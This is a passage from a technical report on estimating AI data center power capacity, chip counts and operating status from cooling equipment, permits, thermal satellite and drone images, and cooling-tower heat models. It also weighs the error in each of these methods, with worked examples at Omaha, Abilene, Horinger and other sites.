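An analyst without the permit would also have to allow for errors in the model. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 137 to 268 MW for an estimate of 191 MW.

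A chip count requires one more formula:

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the power used by other IT equipment, including ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI takes it from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server and applies it to other companies' servers too. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has installed several generations of them at Omaha. If one chip draws between 500 and 1,000 watts, the building could hold from 79,000 to 308,000 chips.

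The last row of the table converts power to H100-equivalents at about 510 and 1,410 per megawatt, the lowest and highest ratios that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* implies for the three finished buildings.

| Quantity | Range | Highest divided by lowest | What widens the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 210.5 to 212 MW | 1.01 | Small difference between model and permit |
| IT power, if the capacity is right | 175 to 210 MW | 1.2 | Unknown cooling overhead |
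| IT power, with the model's usual error | 137 to 268 MW | 2.0 | Error of up to 1.4 times either way |
| Number of chips | 79,000 to 308,000 | 3.9 | Unknown power per chip |
| H100-equivalents | 70,000 to 378,000 | 5.4 | Unknown chip generation |

The ranges for chips and H100-equivalents combine the extremes of each step, so the true values are more likely to be near the middle. Even so, an initial estimate with an error below 1% leads to a final estimate that is uncertain by a factor of about five.

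Epoch AI's page for the Omaha site lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, less than half the estimate from the seven towers, with no explanation for the difference. Some of it could come from the cooling tower ton, which by convention includes the heat of a chiller's compressor. If the towers serve chillers, 210.5 MW of tower capacity would handle only 168 MW of heat from the building. If two of the seven towers are also spares, the other five would handle 120 MW. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives 109 MW of IT power, still 38% above Epoch AI's figure. Google may also have built more cooling than its present servers need, or may run ordinary servers that Epoch AI leaves out.

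Applying the published formula to these towers gives more than twice Epoch AI's own figure, so the agreement between the model and the permit supports only the first step.

### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications show that a unit's real capacity can range from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on its operating temperatures. An air-cooled chiller can remove more heat when the outdoor air is cool or the servers accept warmer water, and a cooling tower works better in dry air, but a photograph of the fans doesn't show these conditions.

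Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. At other sites, it compared the model's predictions with another reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference.

These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model adjusted to fit certain sites will usually fit them better than new ones. A stricter test would be to fix the model, apply it to new sites, and only then compare its estimates with the actual values. Wong and colleagues did something like this with their tower-finding program, TowerScout, which found a smaller share of the towers in unfamiliar cities.

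Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so errors in them may explain part of the disagreement with the model. The factor of 1.4 is the better guide for a new site because it is wider than the range of errors in the comparison. For an estimate of 100 MW, it gives a range of 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside that range.

In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications. The Federation of American Scientists calls the estimates broad and highly variable, citing a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus, which had a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's description fits well-documented sites, but the Federation's is closer for estimates based on cooling equipment alone.

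According to Epoch AI, the IT power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it grows by a factor of 1.4 in about five months, so an error of that size is tolerable for someone following the industry. It would be much less tolerable for an inspector deciding whether a 120 MW site had broken a 100 MW limit.

The estimated total for many sites can be more accurate than the estimates for individual sites. If 25 sites of similar size had unrelated errors, the 80% range for their combined power would shrink to about ±7%. But some errors, such as assuming too low a cooling overhead, affect every site, and adding more sites doesn't reduce them.

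### Mistaken, invisible and spare equipment

The error figures apply only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and so estimated 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter as much.

Evaporation explains most of a gap like this. A 5.5-metre fan might move 200 cubic metres of air a second. If that air warms by 10 to 15 °C as it passes over dry coils, it carries away roughly 2.5 to 3.8 MW. In a cooling tower, the air also picks up water vapor, and evaporating water absorbs so much heat that the same fan can remove about 15 MW, as at Omaha. Confusing the two types can therefore change the power estimate by a factor of four or more.

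Company statements would have helped here. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes about 10% of the site as traditional servers cooled by outside air, with water used only on the hottest days. Such a site would have very little need for a large bank of evaporative towers.

Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller mistake might have gone unnoticed. For example, if an analyst confused two types of dry equipment and overestimated power by 50%, the result would still look plausible. The corrected Fairwater figure also does not test the cooling model, because Epoch AI does not list the model among its sources for that figure. The listed sources include satellite images, company statements, permits and information about chips.

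The model can't be used for the standard Amazon Web Services building, which has no visible fans to count. The obvious substitute is floor area. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) estimated missing power capacities in a list of US data centers using a program trained on sites with known capacities. The program's inputs included floor area, climate and whether the site was hyperscale, the class of the largest data centers. Floor area was by far the most important input, and the program accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity.

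*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) applies a similar method to hyperscale sites and adds a manual check of aerial and satellite images. Reviewers looked at building shape, campus layout and nearby electrical equipment, and excluded or flagged sites that did not fit.

Floor area is a reasonable guide to power when buildings hold similar equipment, but AI has made that assumption much less reliable. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a common non-AI rack at about 10 kilowatts and an Nvidia NVL72 rack at more than 100. A program trained on older halls could badly underestimate the power of a hall full of the newer racks. For an Amazon building, floor area gives a first guess, but an analyst would want a permit or a count of backup generators before relying on it.

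Spare units cause a smaller error. An operator that needs six cooling towers may install seven, so that it can repair one without shutting down any computers. Counting all seven overstates the need by 17%. An image does not show which tower is the spare, and the operator may not have designated one, since it can run all seven at reduced speed. Epoch AI adjusts its model to bring the predictions closer to known IT power, which may already correct for a typical number of spares. The model would still overestimate the power of a data center with more spares than usual.

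The computers may also fill only part of the building. At Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one planned building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies such capacities by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That figure comes from a document and could not have been found by counting fans. Because it is an average for the whole area, a particular building could be nearly full or half empty.

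### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Epoch AI deals with these weaknesses by collecting several estimates for the same site. It has six sources on power for the Stargate data center in Abilene, some of which are direct reports of power capacity, while others come from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. They give between 139 and 190 MW of total facility power per building, so the highest is 37% above the lowest.

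Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building as the most trustworthy and consistent value, though the middle of the range is about 165 MW. Across the site's eight buildings, the difference adds up to roughly 140 MW, about enough to power another building. The choice depends on judgment about which sources to trust, and another analyst might reasonably have chosen a somewhat higher value.

Other figures support the lower value. At 147 MW each, the eight buildings total 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that the developer, Crusoe, planned for the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 MW of IT power for the site, or 103 MW per building. Dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43, near the default for companies other than the largest cloud providers.

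The chip model offers another route to the IT power, and Epoch AI trusts it more than the cooling model when it knows the number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI chose it after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design. For example, an Nvidia B200 chip uses about 1.2 kilowatts. Adding its share of the server's other parts brings this to about 1.83 kilowatts, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 2.09. A building with 50,000 of these chips would need 104 MW, almost exactly the figure for one building at Abilene.

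Nvidia's naming can also make chip counts misleading. A GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200s, and a GB200 NVL72 is a server containing 72 B200s. When a company announces "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch AI finds that it usually means 50,000 B200s. Counting them as superchips would imply 209 MW, and counting them as complete servers would imply an implausible 7.5 GW. The superchip error is easier to miss because 209 MW is plausible for a single building, but an estimate from cooling equipment could help rule it out.

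The six sources that agree at Abilene may not be independent, because a permit, a company report and a statement to investors may all repeat the same design figure. If the developer changed its plans, all three could be wrong. A new image of the cooling equipment would then be valuable, despite its wide margin of error, because it shows what the builders have installed.

Cooling may be ready well before the servers, so Epoch AI overstates what newly installed cooling shows when it says that it indicates how much IT power a site is using today. Epoch AI's own timeline for Horinger allows three months after one building's completion to install its servers.

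### The doubts of Heim and Pilz

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz raised doubts in late 2024 about using satellite images to determine power consumption, chip type and the number of chips. Epoch AI's results make it possible to test those doubts.

The doubt about power has weakened the most, because an analyst who correctly identifies the cooling equipment can usually estimate power capacity to within a factor of 1.4. Actual consumption is harder to estimate. The Federation points out that an analyst can count cooling towers but not determine how fast their fans are turning.

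Images sometimes show that fans are turning. At Horinger, Epoch AI saw colored streaks on some of the cooling tower fans. Such streaks can appear because many satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. Epoch AI also saw condensed water vapor above some of the towers, and took both as signs that buildings were operating. Neither sign shows how fast the fans were turning or how many megawatts the buildings were using, so Heim and Pilz are still right about actual consumption.

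The doubt about chip type remains largely unresolved, because Epoch AI has to infer the type from a site's owner and opening date. It assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. It therefore assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

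The inference matters because chips differ so much in performance per watt. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five sites or buildings, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Site or building | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, building 1 | Google TPUs, from April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
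| Google Omaha, building 3 | Google TPUs, from June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| Microsoft Fairwater | Nvidia B200 | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

An analyst who assumed that Horinger held the same chips as Abilene would estimate its capacity at about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. That error is larger than any the cooling model is likely to introduce. At Omaha, the same 79 MW supported nearly three times as much computing in 2026 as in 2024. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building with the same power will hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, ten times as many as the first.

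Estimates of the number of chips are calculated from the power and the chip type, so errors in either affect the result. Images taken before the roof goes on might provide an independent count, but otherwise the best counts come from company statements.

Epoch AI's workaround works well for companies whose purchases it can follow. It risks circular reasoning, because Epoch AI's records of who owns which chips draw partly on its analysis of data centers. Its figures for xAI's chips, for example, come from estimates of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it avoids this problem by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. If a government secretly bought chips and put them in an unnamed building, there would be no ownership data to use. Analysts might still be able to estimate the building's power from its cooling equipment to within a factor of 1.4, but its computing capacity could vary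 several-fold depending on which chips the government had obtained.

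## Using thermal images to tell whether a facility is running

Counting cooling fans gives a data center's power capacity, but an empty building can have the same fans as a full one. Thermal images can help tell them apart, because the surfaces of a working cooler are warmer than those of an idle one. This difference is easy to see from a drone but much harder from orbit, and it doesn't show how many megawatts the facility is using.

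### What a thermal camera measures

Only part of the radiation that a thermal camera records comes from the surface itself. The rest is radiation from above that the surface reflects, plus radiation from the air below the camera:

L = τ [ε B(T) + (1 − ε) R] + A

L is the radiation that reaches the camera. The surface emits εB(T), where ε is its emissivity and B(T) is what a perfect emitter would give off at the surface's temperature T. The surface also reflects a share 1 − ε of R, the radiation falling on it from above. A share τ of the emitted and reflected radiation gets through the air, and the air emits A toward the camera. The brightness temperature calculated from L equals the true surface temperature only if the emissivity is 1 and the air has no effect.

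A small error in emissivity can hide a working cooler. If a roof at 27 °C has an emissivity of 0.9 and reflects almost no radiation from a cold night sky, it looks about 7 °C too cold at a wavelength of 11 micrometres but only about 3 °C too cold at 4.5 micrometres, because mid-wave radiation rises more steeply with temperature. This gives the HotSat satellites an advantage over Landsat. But HotSat-2's standard product is a brightness temperature, so an analyst comparing a painted steel roof with bare aluminum coils has to allow for their different emissivities.

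Water vapor and carbon dioxide in the air add further errors. Over cities, errors in satellite surface temperatures can reach 3 to 5 °C or more, according to *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues, 2025). *HeatMat* (2026) compared a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat image and found a similar pattern of warm and cool places but different absolute temperatures. Temperature differences within one image are more reliable, because the air affects neighboring pixels almost equally.

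Mid-wave cameras have an additional source of error by day, when R includes sunlight. Under a high sun, a surface that reflects a tenth of the sunlight can look 10 °C too warm at 3.8 micrometres. In HotSat-2's daytime band, which starts at about 4.3 micrometres, the error is closer to 2 °C. The narrower band does not correct for roofs that the sun has actually heated.

### Why megawatts of waste heat look faint

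Thermal cameras hardly detect the warm air that carries away most of the heat, because nitrogen and oxygen emit almost no infrared radiation in the bands the cameras use. Water vapor and carbon dioxide do emit infrared, but they absorb and emit little in those bands. The image therefore shows the fan blades, guards and coils that the exhaust has warmed.

Between June and October 2025, Arizona State University researchers measured air temperatures directly by driving cars with sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from 36 to 169 MW. Their paper, *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), reports that air left the condensers 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. Downwind air averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than upwind air, and the effect was detectable for about 500 metres.

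Fan decks should therefore be roughly 8 to 14 °C warmer than their surroundings. Suppose a deck of 100 square metres is at 35 °C and its surroundings are at 20 °C, slightly more than the measured range. The extra heat it radiates is

extra radiation = ε σ × area × (T_deck⁴ − T_surroundings⁴)

Here σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With an emissivity near 1, the result is about 9 kW. If fans covered the whole deck, dry coolers could release about 15 MW through it, and cooling towers like Google's in Omaha about 60 MW. In both cases, the radiation is less than a thousandth of the heat passing through the deck.

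A satellite pixel that is larger than the deck dilutes the signal further:

rise in pixel temperature ≈ share of pixel that is warm × temperature difference

The table applies this to the same deck. MODIS is a NASA sensor that maps the whole Earth daily, and ECOSTRESS is a NASA thermal instrument on the International Space Station.

| Instrument | Pixel width | How much of a pixel the deck fills | Rise in pixel temperature |
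|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, on an enhanced grid | 500 m | 0.04% | 0.006 °C |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 1% | 0.15 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | 2% | 0.3 °C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Area of about 8 pixels | Up to 15 °C |

HotSat-2's advantage is slightly smaller than the table suggests. A square deck is less than three HotSat-2 pixels wide, so usually only four pixels would lie entirely on the deck, and the telescope's blur would mix some of the surroundings' signal into those four. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says that the earlier satellite could measure temperature differences of 2 °C or better. At that sensitivity, a deck at full warmth would stand out clearly, but one only 2 or 3 °C warmer than its surroundings might not.

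Landsat's thermal data have less detail than their pixel size suggests. *HeatCast* (2026) lists them as 100-metre measurements resampled to a 30-metre grid. A larger data center isn't much easier to detect, because builders usually spread coolers along rows hundreds of metres long. A dry-cooled 100 MW site needs around 700 square metres of fans, which would warm a Landsat pixel by about 1 °C if they all stood inside it, but they warm each pixel less when they are spread across several.

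The roof over the servers is a poor target at any resolution. A well-insulated roof might let through 7.5 watts per square metre when the air beneath it is 30 °C warmer than the air outside. In a light breeze, an outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmed, so the roof would be at most about 0.75 °C warmer than the roof of an idle facility. The camera measures only the top surface, so anything about the interior must be inferred from the coolers, although SatVu's Thomas Cobti said in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* that thermal images show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure."

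You cannot determine a cooler's load from its temperature alone, even with a perfect measurement, because the heat it removes also depends on air flow. If a cooler's fans slow to half speed and its exhaust is still 10 °C warmer than the outside air, the cooler removes half as much heat but looks the same in a thermal image. Many coolers adjust their fans this way, so a warm deck can mean that the hall is nearly full or half empty.

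### Comparing coolers with idle roofs at night

Since absolute temperatures are unreliable, an analyst has to rely on comparisons:

1. Mark the coolers on a sharp optical image, along with some control roofs nearby. The best controls are similar buildings that are finished but idle.
2. Order a thermal image for a clear, calm night, several hours after sunset.
3. Line up the two images. UP42 lists a position error of up to 15 metres for most of HotSat-2's temperature data, enough to shift a cooler by four pixels.
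4. Measure how much warmer the coolers are than the controls.
5. Repeat this over several weeks, from a similar angle, and look for units that switch on.

Comparing the change at the coolers with the change at the controls removes most of the effect of the weather:

change from operation ≈ (coolers − controls) after − (coolers − controls) before

If the coolers warm from 8 °C to 21 °C between two images while the control roof warms from 9 °C to 12 °C, the coolers have warmed by 10 °C relative to the roof. Warmer weather accounts for about 3 °C of the coolers' 13 °C rise. Subtracting the earlier temperature difference from the later one also largely cancels the constant part of any emissivity error.

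Night images are useful because the sun can heat a roof more than servers do. Zhan and colleagues report that on clear days some surfaces are 20 to 30 °C warmer than the air, while at night surfaces are often slightly cooler than the air. HotSat-1's orbit was suitable because it crossed the equator northward at 00:39 local time. Landsat is less useful because it normally passes in the morning. ECOSTRESS takes images at all hours, including past midnight, according to NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026), but its pixels are too wide to separate the coolers from the roof. Concrete can stay warm for much of the night, so the control roof needs to be made of similar material.

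Wind cools surfaces and can erase faint temperature differences, such as the slight warmth of a roof. It has less effect on a fan deck, which the exhaust keeps reheating. Viewing angle can also change the result, since a tilted camera captures more wall and less of the fans. Neighboring factories are a serious problem for Landsat, whose pixels may include both the factory and the data center, but usually not for HotSat-2.

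On a cold night, a few coolers may handle the whole load while the rest stand idle, so one cold row in winter is weak evidence that a hall is empty. A row that stays cold through several hot nights is much stronger evidence, though the facility might still be sending its heat into a river or lake, where an analyst would look for warm water instead.

Warm coolers are good evidence that something is producing heat, though it may not be computers. Before a hall opens, engineers often test its cooling with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for servers. A test may last days or weeks, so warmth that persists for months is better evidence of operation than warmth in a single image. More frequent images would make it easier to check whether the warmth persists. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) describes plans for up to 20 observations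 a day of important sites once SatVu has ten or more satellites.

### Satellite images of Rockdale, Abilene and Atlanta

The best-known thermal satellite image of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it on December 16, 2025, and described it as revealing "near-real-time activity." The image came from HotSat-1, which had failed two years earlier, so the activity it showed was at least two years old. SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests it is probably the 700 MW site owned by Riot Platforms.

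SatVu says the image clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. That is plausible for coolers, since the expected temperature difference is several times the camera's sensitivity. But the release doesn't include the image's date, load figures or an operator's record of which units were on, so readers cannot check the claim. SatVu also says the image shows which substations were under load. However, a slightly warm transformer could be idle, because transformers give off some heat whenever they have voltage, even if they supply no power.

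HotSat-2 has so far added little public evidence about data centers. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented images of two refineries and a gas plant. The satellite imaged one of the refineries, Hermanos Díaz in Cuba, two days before the Cuban government announced its first products refined from domestic crude. Investors would like the same early warning about data centers, but SatVu published the image on May 7, after the announcement, so it is not a successful prediction. A refinery is also an easier target, because its furnaces and flares are hundreds of degrees hotter than a fan deck. UP42 uses a HotSat-2 image of the Abilene data center to illustrate a product page, but gives no temperatures and draws no conclusion about which buildings were running.

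Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin-Madison also looked at the QTS Atlanta 1 data center, using free Landsat 8 thermal images from January to June 2022. In a poster hosted online by HAQAST, a NASA applied science team, they report that the data center was visibly warmer than the surrounding infrastructure. They connect this with excess heat from the facility.

The Atlanta result is weak evidence of waste heat because a large roof in morning sunlight can look warmer than the smaller buildings and trees around it even if the servers are off. *Land Cover Types Drive the Surface Temperature* (Defourny, 2025) reports that, in one city, Landsat temperatures averaged about 9 °C above the city mean for built-up land and about 7 °C below it for broadleaf trees. Friedland and Holloway do not report a comparison with a warehouse of similar size and roof material, which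 would be a simple test of their interpretation. They plan to study how the heat signatures of several data centers change over time, which could be more informative.

### Drone surveys at Garland and Vineland

Drones avoid the dilution problem because they fly close enough to see individual fans. SynMax, an energy data company, uses drones to check whether facilities have started up. It planned to charge about $1,000 for a requested scan. Its two published data center surveys are the clearest public examples of the method.

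On November 7, 2025, SynMax surveyed a data center in Garland, Texas, where two sections were already running. SynMax's *Beyond Completion* reports that a third section, TX03, looked just as warm as those two, although an industry database listed its expected online date as December 31. A fourth, TX04, was clearly cold, which was consistent with its expected date of October 2026. The running and idle sections in the same survey served as controls.

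SynMax concluded that TX03 was "already active and drawing power." The warmth supports this, but a load-bank test seven weeks before opening could look the same, and SynMax does not report a second flight. It also gives no temperatures, so "identical" is a visual judgment. Even if TX03 was already serving customers, SynMax's clients could not tell from the image how many megawatts to add to their models.

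Industry data listed two 50 MW units at Nebius' data center in Vineland, New Jersey, as operational, one since October 2025 and the other since February 2026. But SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that when the site was surveyed on March 9, 2026, the first unit had a full set of rooftop coolers that were uniformly cold, and the second was still a steel frame.

An ordinary photograph was enough to show that the second unit was not running. The first unit better demonstrates the use of thermal imaging, because an ordinary photograph of its finished roof would have seemed to confirm the reported opening. SynMax is probably right that a fully loaded 50 MW hall would have looked warm. But a hall with only 1 or 2 MW of servers might need just one or two coolers, and SynMax doesn't say how small a load its survey could detect.

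Images from a single flight can also make a working facility look idle. SynMax found very few panels running at a Texas solar farm on a Sunday afternoon in November 2025, although the plant had been online since January. It attributed this to negative electricity prices, which made generating unprofitable. A bitcoin mine may likewise switch off when power is expensive, so one that looks cold on a hot afternoon may be back at full load by midnight.

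| Site | Instrument | Published result | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, Texas | HotSat-1 | Active and dormant parts visible | No date or operating records |
| Abilene, Texas | HotSat-2 | Sample image | No analysis |
| QTS Atlanta 1 | Landsat 8 | Warmer than its surroundings | No similar idle roof for comparison |
| Garland, Texas | Drone | One section warm before its expected opening | No repeat flight or load data |
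| Vineland, New Jersey | Drone | Coolers cold five months after reported opening | Smallest detectable load unknown |

No one appears to have published a test, using metered load, of how accurately thermal images can distinguish running data-center halls from idle ones or estimate the megawatts they use. The companies that sell the images may have run such tests privately, but buyers have no way to judge them.

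In a simple test, analysts would classify thermal images of 20 running and 20 idle halls without knowing which were which, then compare their answers with meter readings. Even if they made no mistakes, the true error rate for each group could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Bitcoin mines would be good for testing megawatt estimates, because their load sometimes falls sharply within an hour while the roof, coolers and surroundings stay the same.

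### Studies of land warming around data centers

If data centers warmed the land for kilometers around them, even coarse satellite images could show when one was running. In March 2026, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, reported warming on that scale. They used MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid, together with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. For each site they calculated

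temperature increase = monthly temperature − average temperature of the preceding months

The researchers removed seasonal effects and lined up the sites by the date each started operating. The average temperature increase was 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C across sites. They found an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers away and some effect out to 10 kilometers.

This calculation does not separate the effect of waste heat from that of construction. Between the "before" and "after" periods, builders replaced fields or trees with roofs, roads and parking lots, and Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the sites with new warehouses of similar size. The writer Andy Masley calculated that construction alone could produce the average result. If roofs and pavement are 20 °C warmer than grass, covering a tenth of a 500-metre pixel (25,000 square metres) with them raises the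 pixel's average temperature by 2 °C.

The waste heat was also too small to explain the warming in the study. Masley considered a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometers, where that warming was about 1.5 °C. A 100 MW data center would supply 12.5 watts per square meter of that circle if all its heat went into the ground. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square meter. Masley thinks it would be generous to assume that 2 to 5% of the heat reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

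Most of the sites were much smaller than 100 MW. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, puts them at around 10 to 20 MW. A 15 MW site would supply less than 2 watts per square metre of Masley's circle, enough for about 0.2 °C of warming even if none of the heat blew away, which is impossible.

The energy calculation is strong evidence against waste heat as the main cause, but construction does not fully explain the results either. The average temperature jumps at the reported start of operations, whereas builders change a site over many months. Waste heat does not easily explain a sudden jump either, because operators usually add servers gradually. Masley first attributed the jump to the completion of roofs and parking lots, then withdrew the explanation for roofs and called the graph "a deep mystery." Inaccurate opening dates in the database might partly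 explain the jump.

*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study, published in *Environmental Research Letters*, that did use control sites. It analyzed 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centers near Tokyo. During the day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields it replaced. At night, waste heat caused minimal warming. The temperature increases in the earlier study would have required 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities could release.

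The Tokyo results weaken both the claim that waste heat warms the land for kilometers and Masley's assumption that a new building always looks warmer than grass. A pale roof can look cooler than a dry field, though a dark parking lot can look much warmer. Twelve sites in one region are too few to establish the average effect worldwide, but they show that a new roof can cool a site more than the servers warm it. An analyst who expected running data centers to warm their surroundings by day would have misread these sites.

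A 2026 student project at Virginia Tech found less warming near data centers, about 0.35 °C. It compared the temperature change of the land immediately around each site with the change in rings farther out. This removes regional weather and climate trends, but the outer rings may not have gained the same roofs and pavement, so the 0.35 °C could still include the effect of construction.

These findings don't conflict with the warm air that Arizona State University measured near Phoenix, since air downwind of a data center can be warmer without noticeably heating the ground. To isolate the effect of waste heat on the land, researchers could take their "before" images when a building is complete but has few servers. Those images would already include the roof and parking lot, so if the site later warmed more at night than a similar building nearby, most of the extra warming would come from the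 servers and their cooling equipment.

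## Measuring heat output and water use at cooling towers

A warm fan deck shows that a cooler is running but not how many megawatts of heat it is removing. Cooling towers are a partial exception, because US government scientists have spent decades learning to estimate their heat output from images. The scientists wanted to estimate production at factories that might be making material for nuclear and other weapons. These factories usually shed more heat when they produce more, and many use fan-driven towers similar to a data center's. Most of a tower's heat leaves as water vapor, so an estimate of its heat output is also an estimate of its water use.

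### From exhaust temperature to megawatts

The most developed method comes from Savannah River National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in South Carolina. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes the laboratory's software, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sponsored.

Inside a fan-driven tower, the air picks up heat and moisture in a packing material called the fill and leaves through a round opening at the top, the throat. The heat it carries away is

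heat output = air flow × (energy per kilogram of exhaust − energy per kilogram of incoming air)

The heat a fan removes includes the heat that the water absorbed when it evaporated. Suppose the outdoor air is at 20 °C with 50% relative humidity, and a 5.5-metre fan moves 200 cubic metres of air a second. If the exhaust is at 30 °C and saturated with moisture, the fan removes about 14 MW of heat, close to the estimate for each of Google's fans in Omaha. An error of 1 °C in the exhaust temperature would change the result by about 9%.

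The method is much less accurate for a lightly loaded tower. If the same fan removes only 2 MW, the exhaust is at about 17 °C, which is colder than the outdoor air, and an error of 1 °C changes the estimate by a third. In the laboratory's tests, one tower's exhaust averaged 1.2 °C colder than the incoming air while its fan was running and its water was losing heat. An analyst who looked only for warm coolers could mistake such a tower for an idle one.

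To get from a thermal image to megawatts, an analyst using the software would:

1. Measure the apparent temperature of the throat.
2. Correct it for the tower's inner surfaces and the vapor above them, which gives the temperature of the exhaust air.
3. Guess the temperature of the water entering the tower, and let the model calculate the exhaust temperature in that day's weather.
4. Adjust the guess until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the corrected one.
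5. Take the heat output from the matching calculation.

The correction is needed because the camera records the fan blades and inner walls instead of the air, and the blades also reflect some of the cold sky. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2008) found that the vapor alone could cause an error of up to 1 °C. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) reports corrections of about 1 to 9 °C when the tower's shape and materials are included.

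The software calculates the correction with a formula fitted to 32,400 simulated cases. The formula has seven inputs, including the emissivity of the fan blades, the temperature of the sky and the viewing angle. In Aleman and Garrett's example, the formula implies that the camera would read 1.8 °C too low. If the blades had an emissivity of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the error would be 2.9 °C. A 14 MW estimate could therefore be off by about 10% if the blade material is unknown.

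The analyst also needs the weather, the camera's position and the tower's dimensions, including the depth of the fill, which is hidden inside. The hardest inputs to get are the flows of air and water. The software can estimate the water flow from the area of the tower's deck, but when the fans are on, the analyst has to supply the air flow. For a data center with variable-speed fans, assuming full speed would give only an upper limit on the heat output.

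### Tests at Savannah River

The laboratory tested the model on towers at its own site, using measurements from 2004 and 2005. The table shows how much the water cooled in two of the towers. For a known water flow, heat output is proportional to this temperature drop, so the percentages in the last column also apply to heat output.

| Tower | Fan | Measured drop | Modeled drop | Average error | Error relative to measured drop |
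|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area | On | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C | 19% |
| H-Area | On | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C | 22% |
| F-Area | Off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C | 65% |
| H-Area | Off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C | 53% |

The model's average for the F-Area tower with the fan on was almost exactly right, but only because errors in both directions cancelled. A typical single reading was off by about a fifth. For the H-Area tower with the fan on, the previous version of the software was more accurate than the updated one, with an average error of 0.45 °C.

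The large errors with fans off matter for the software's original purpose. Aleman and Garrett write that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans off. A data center might also run its towers this way in cold weather or when it is only partly full.

These results also overstate the method's accuracy, because the laboratory used water temperatures measured on the ground instead of temperatures from images. They test the model of air and water flow but not the correction for blades and vapor. The researchers had suitable images, since *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)* describes thermal pictures of the six-fan F-Area tower taken from helicopters. But Aleman and Garrett report no test that estimates heat from an image and compares it with measured heat. An outside analyst would also have errors in the throat temperature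 and both flows, so the total error would probably be well above 20%.

### What a satellite could resolve

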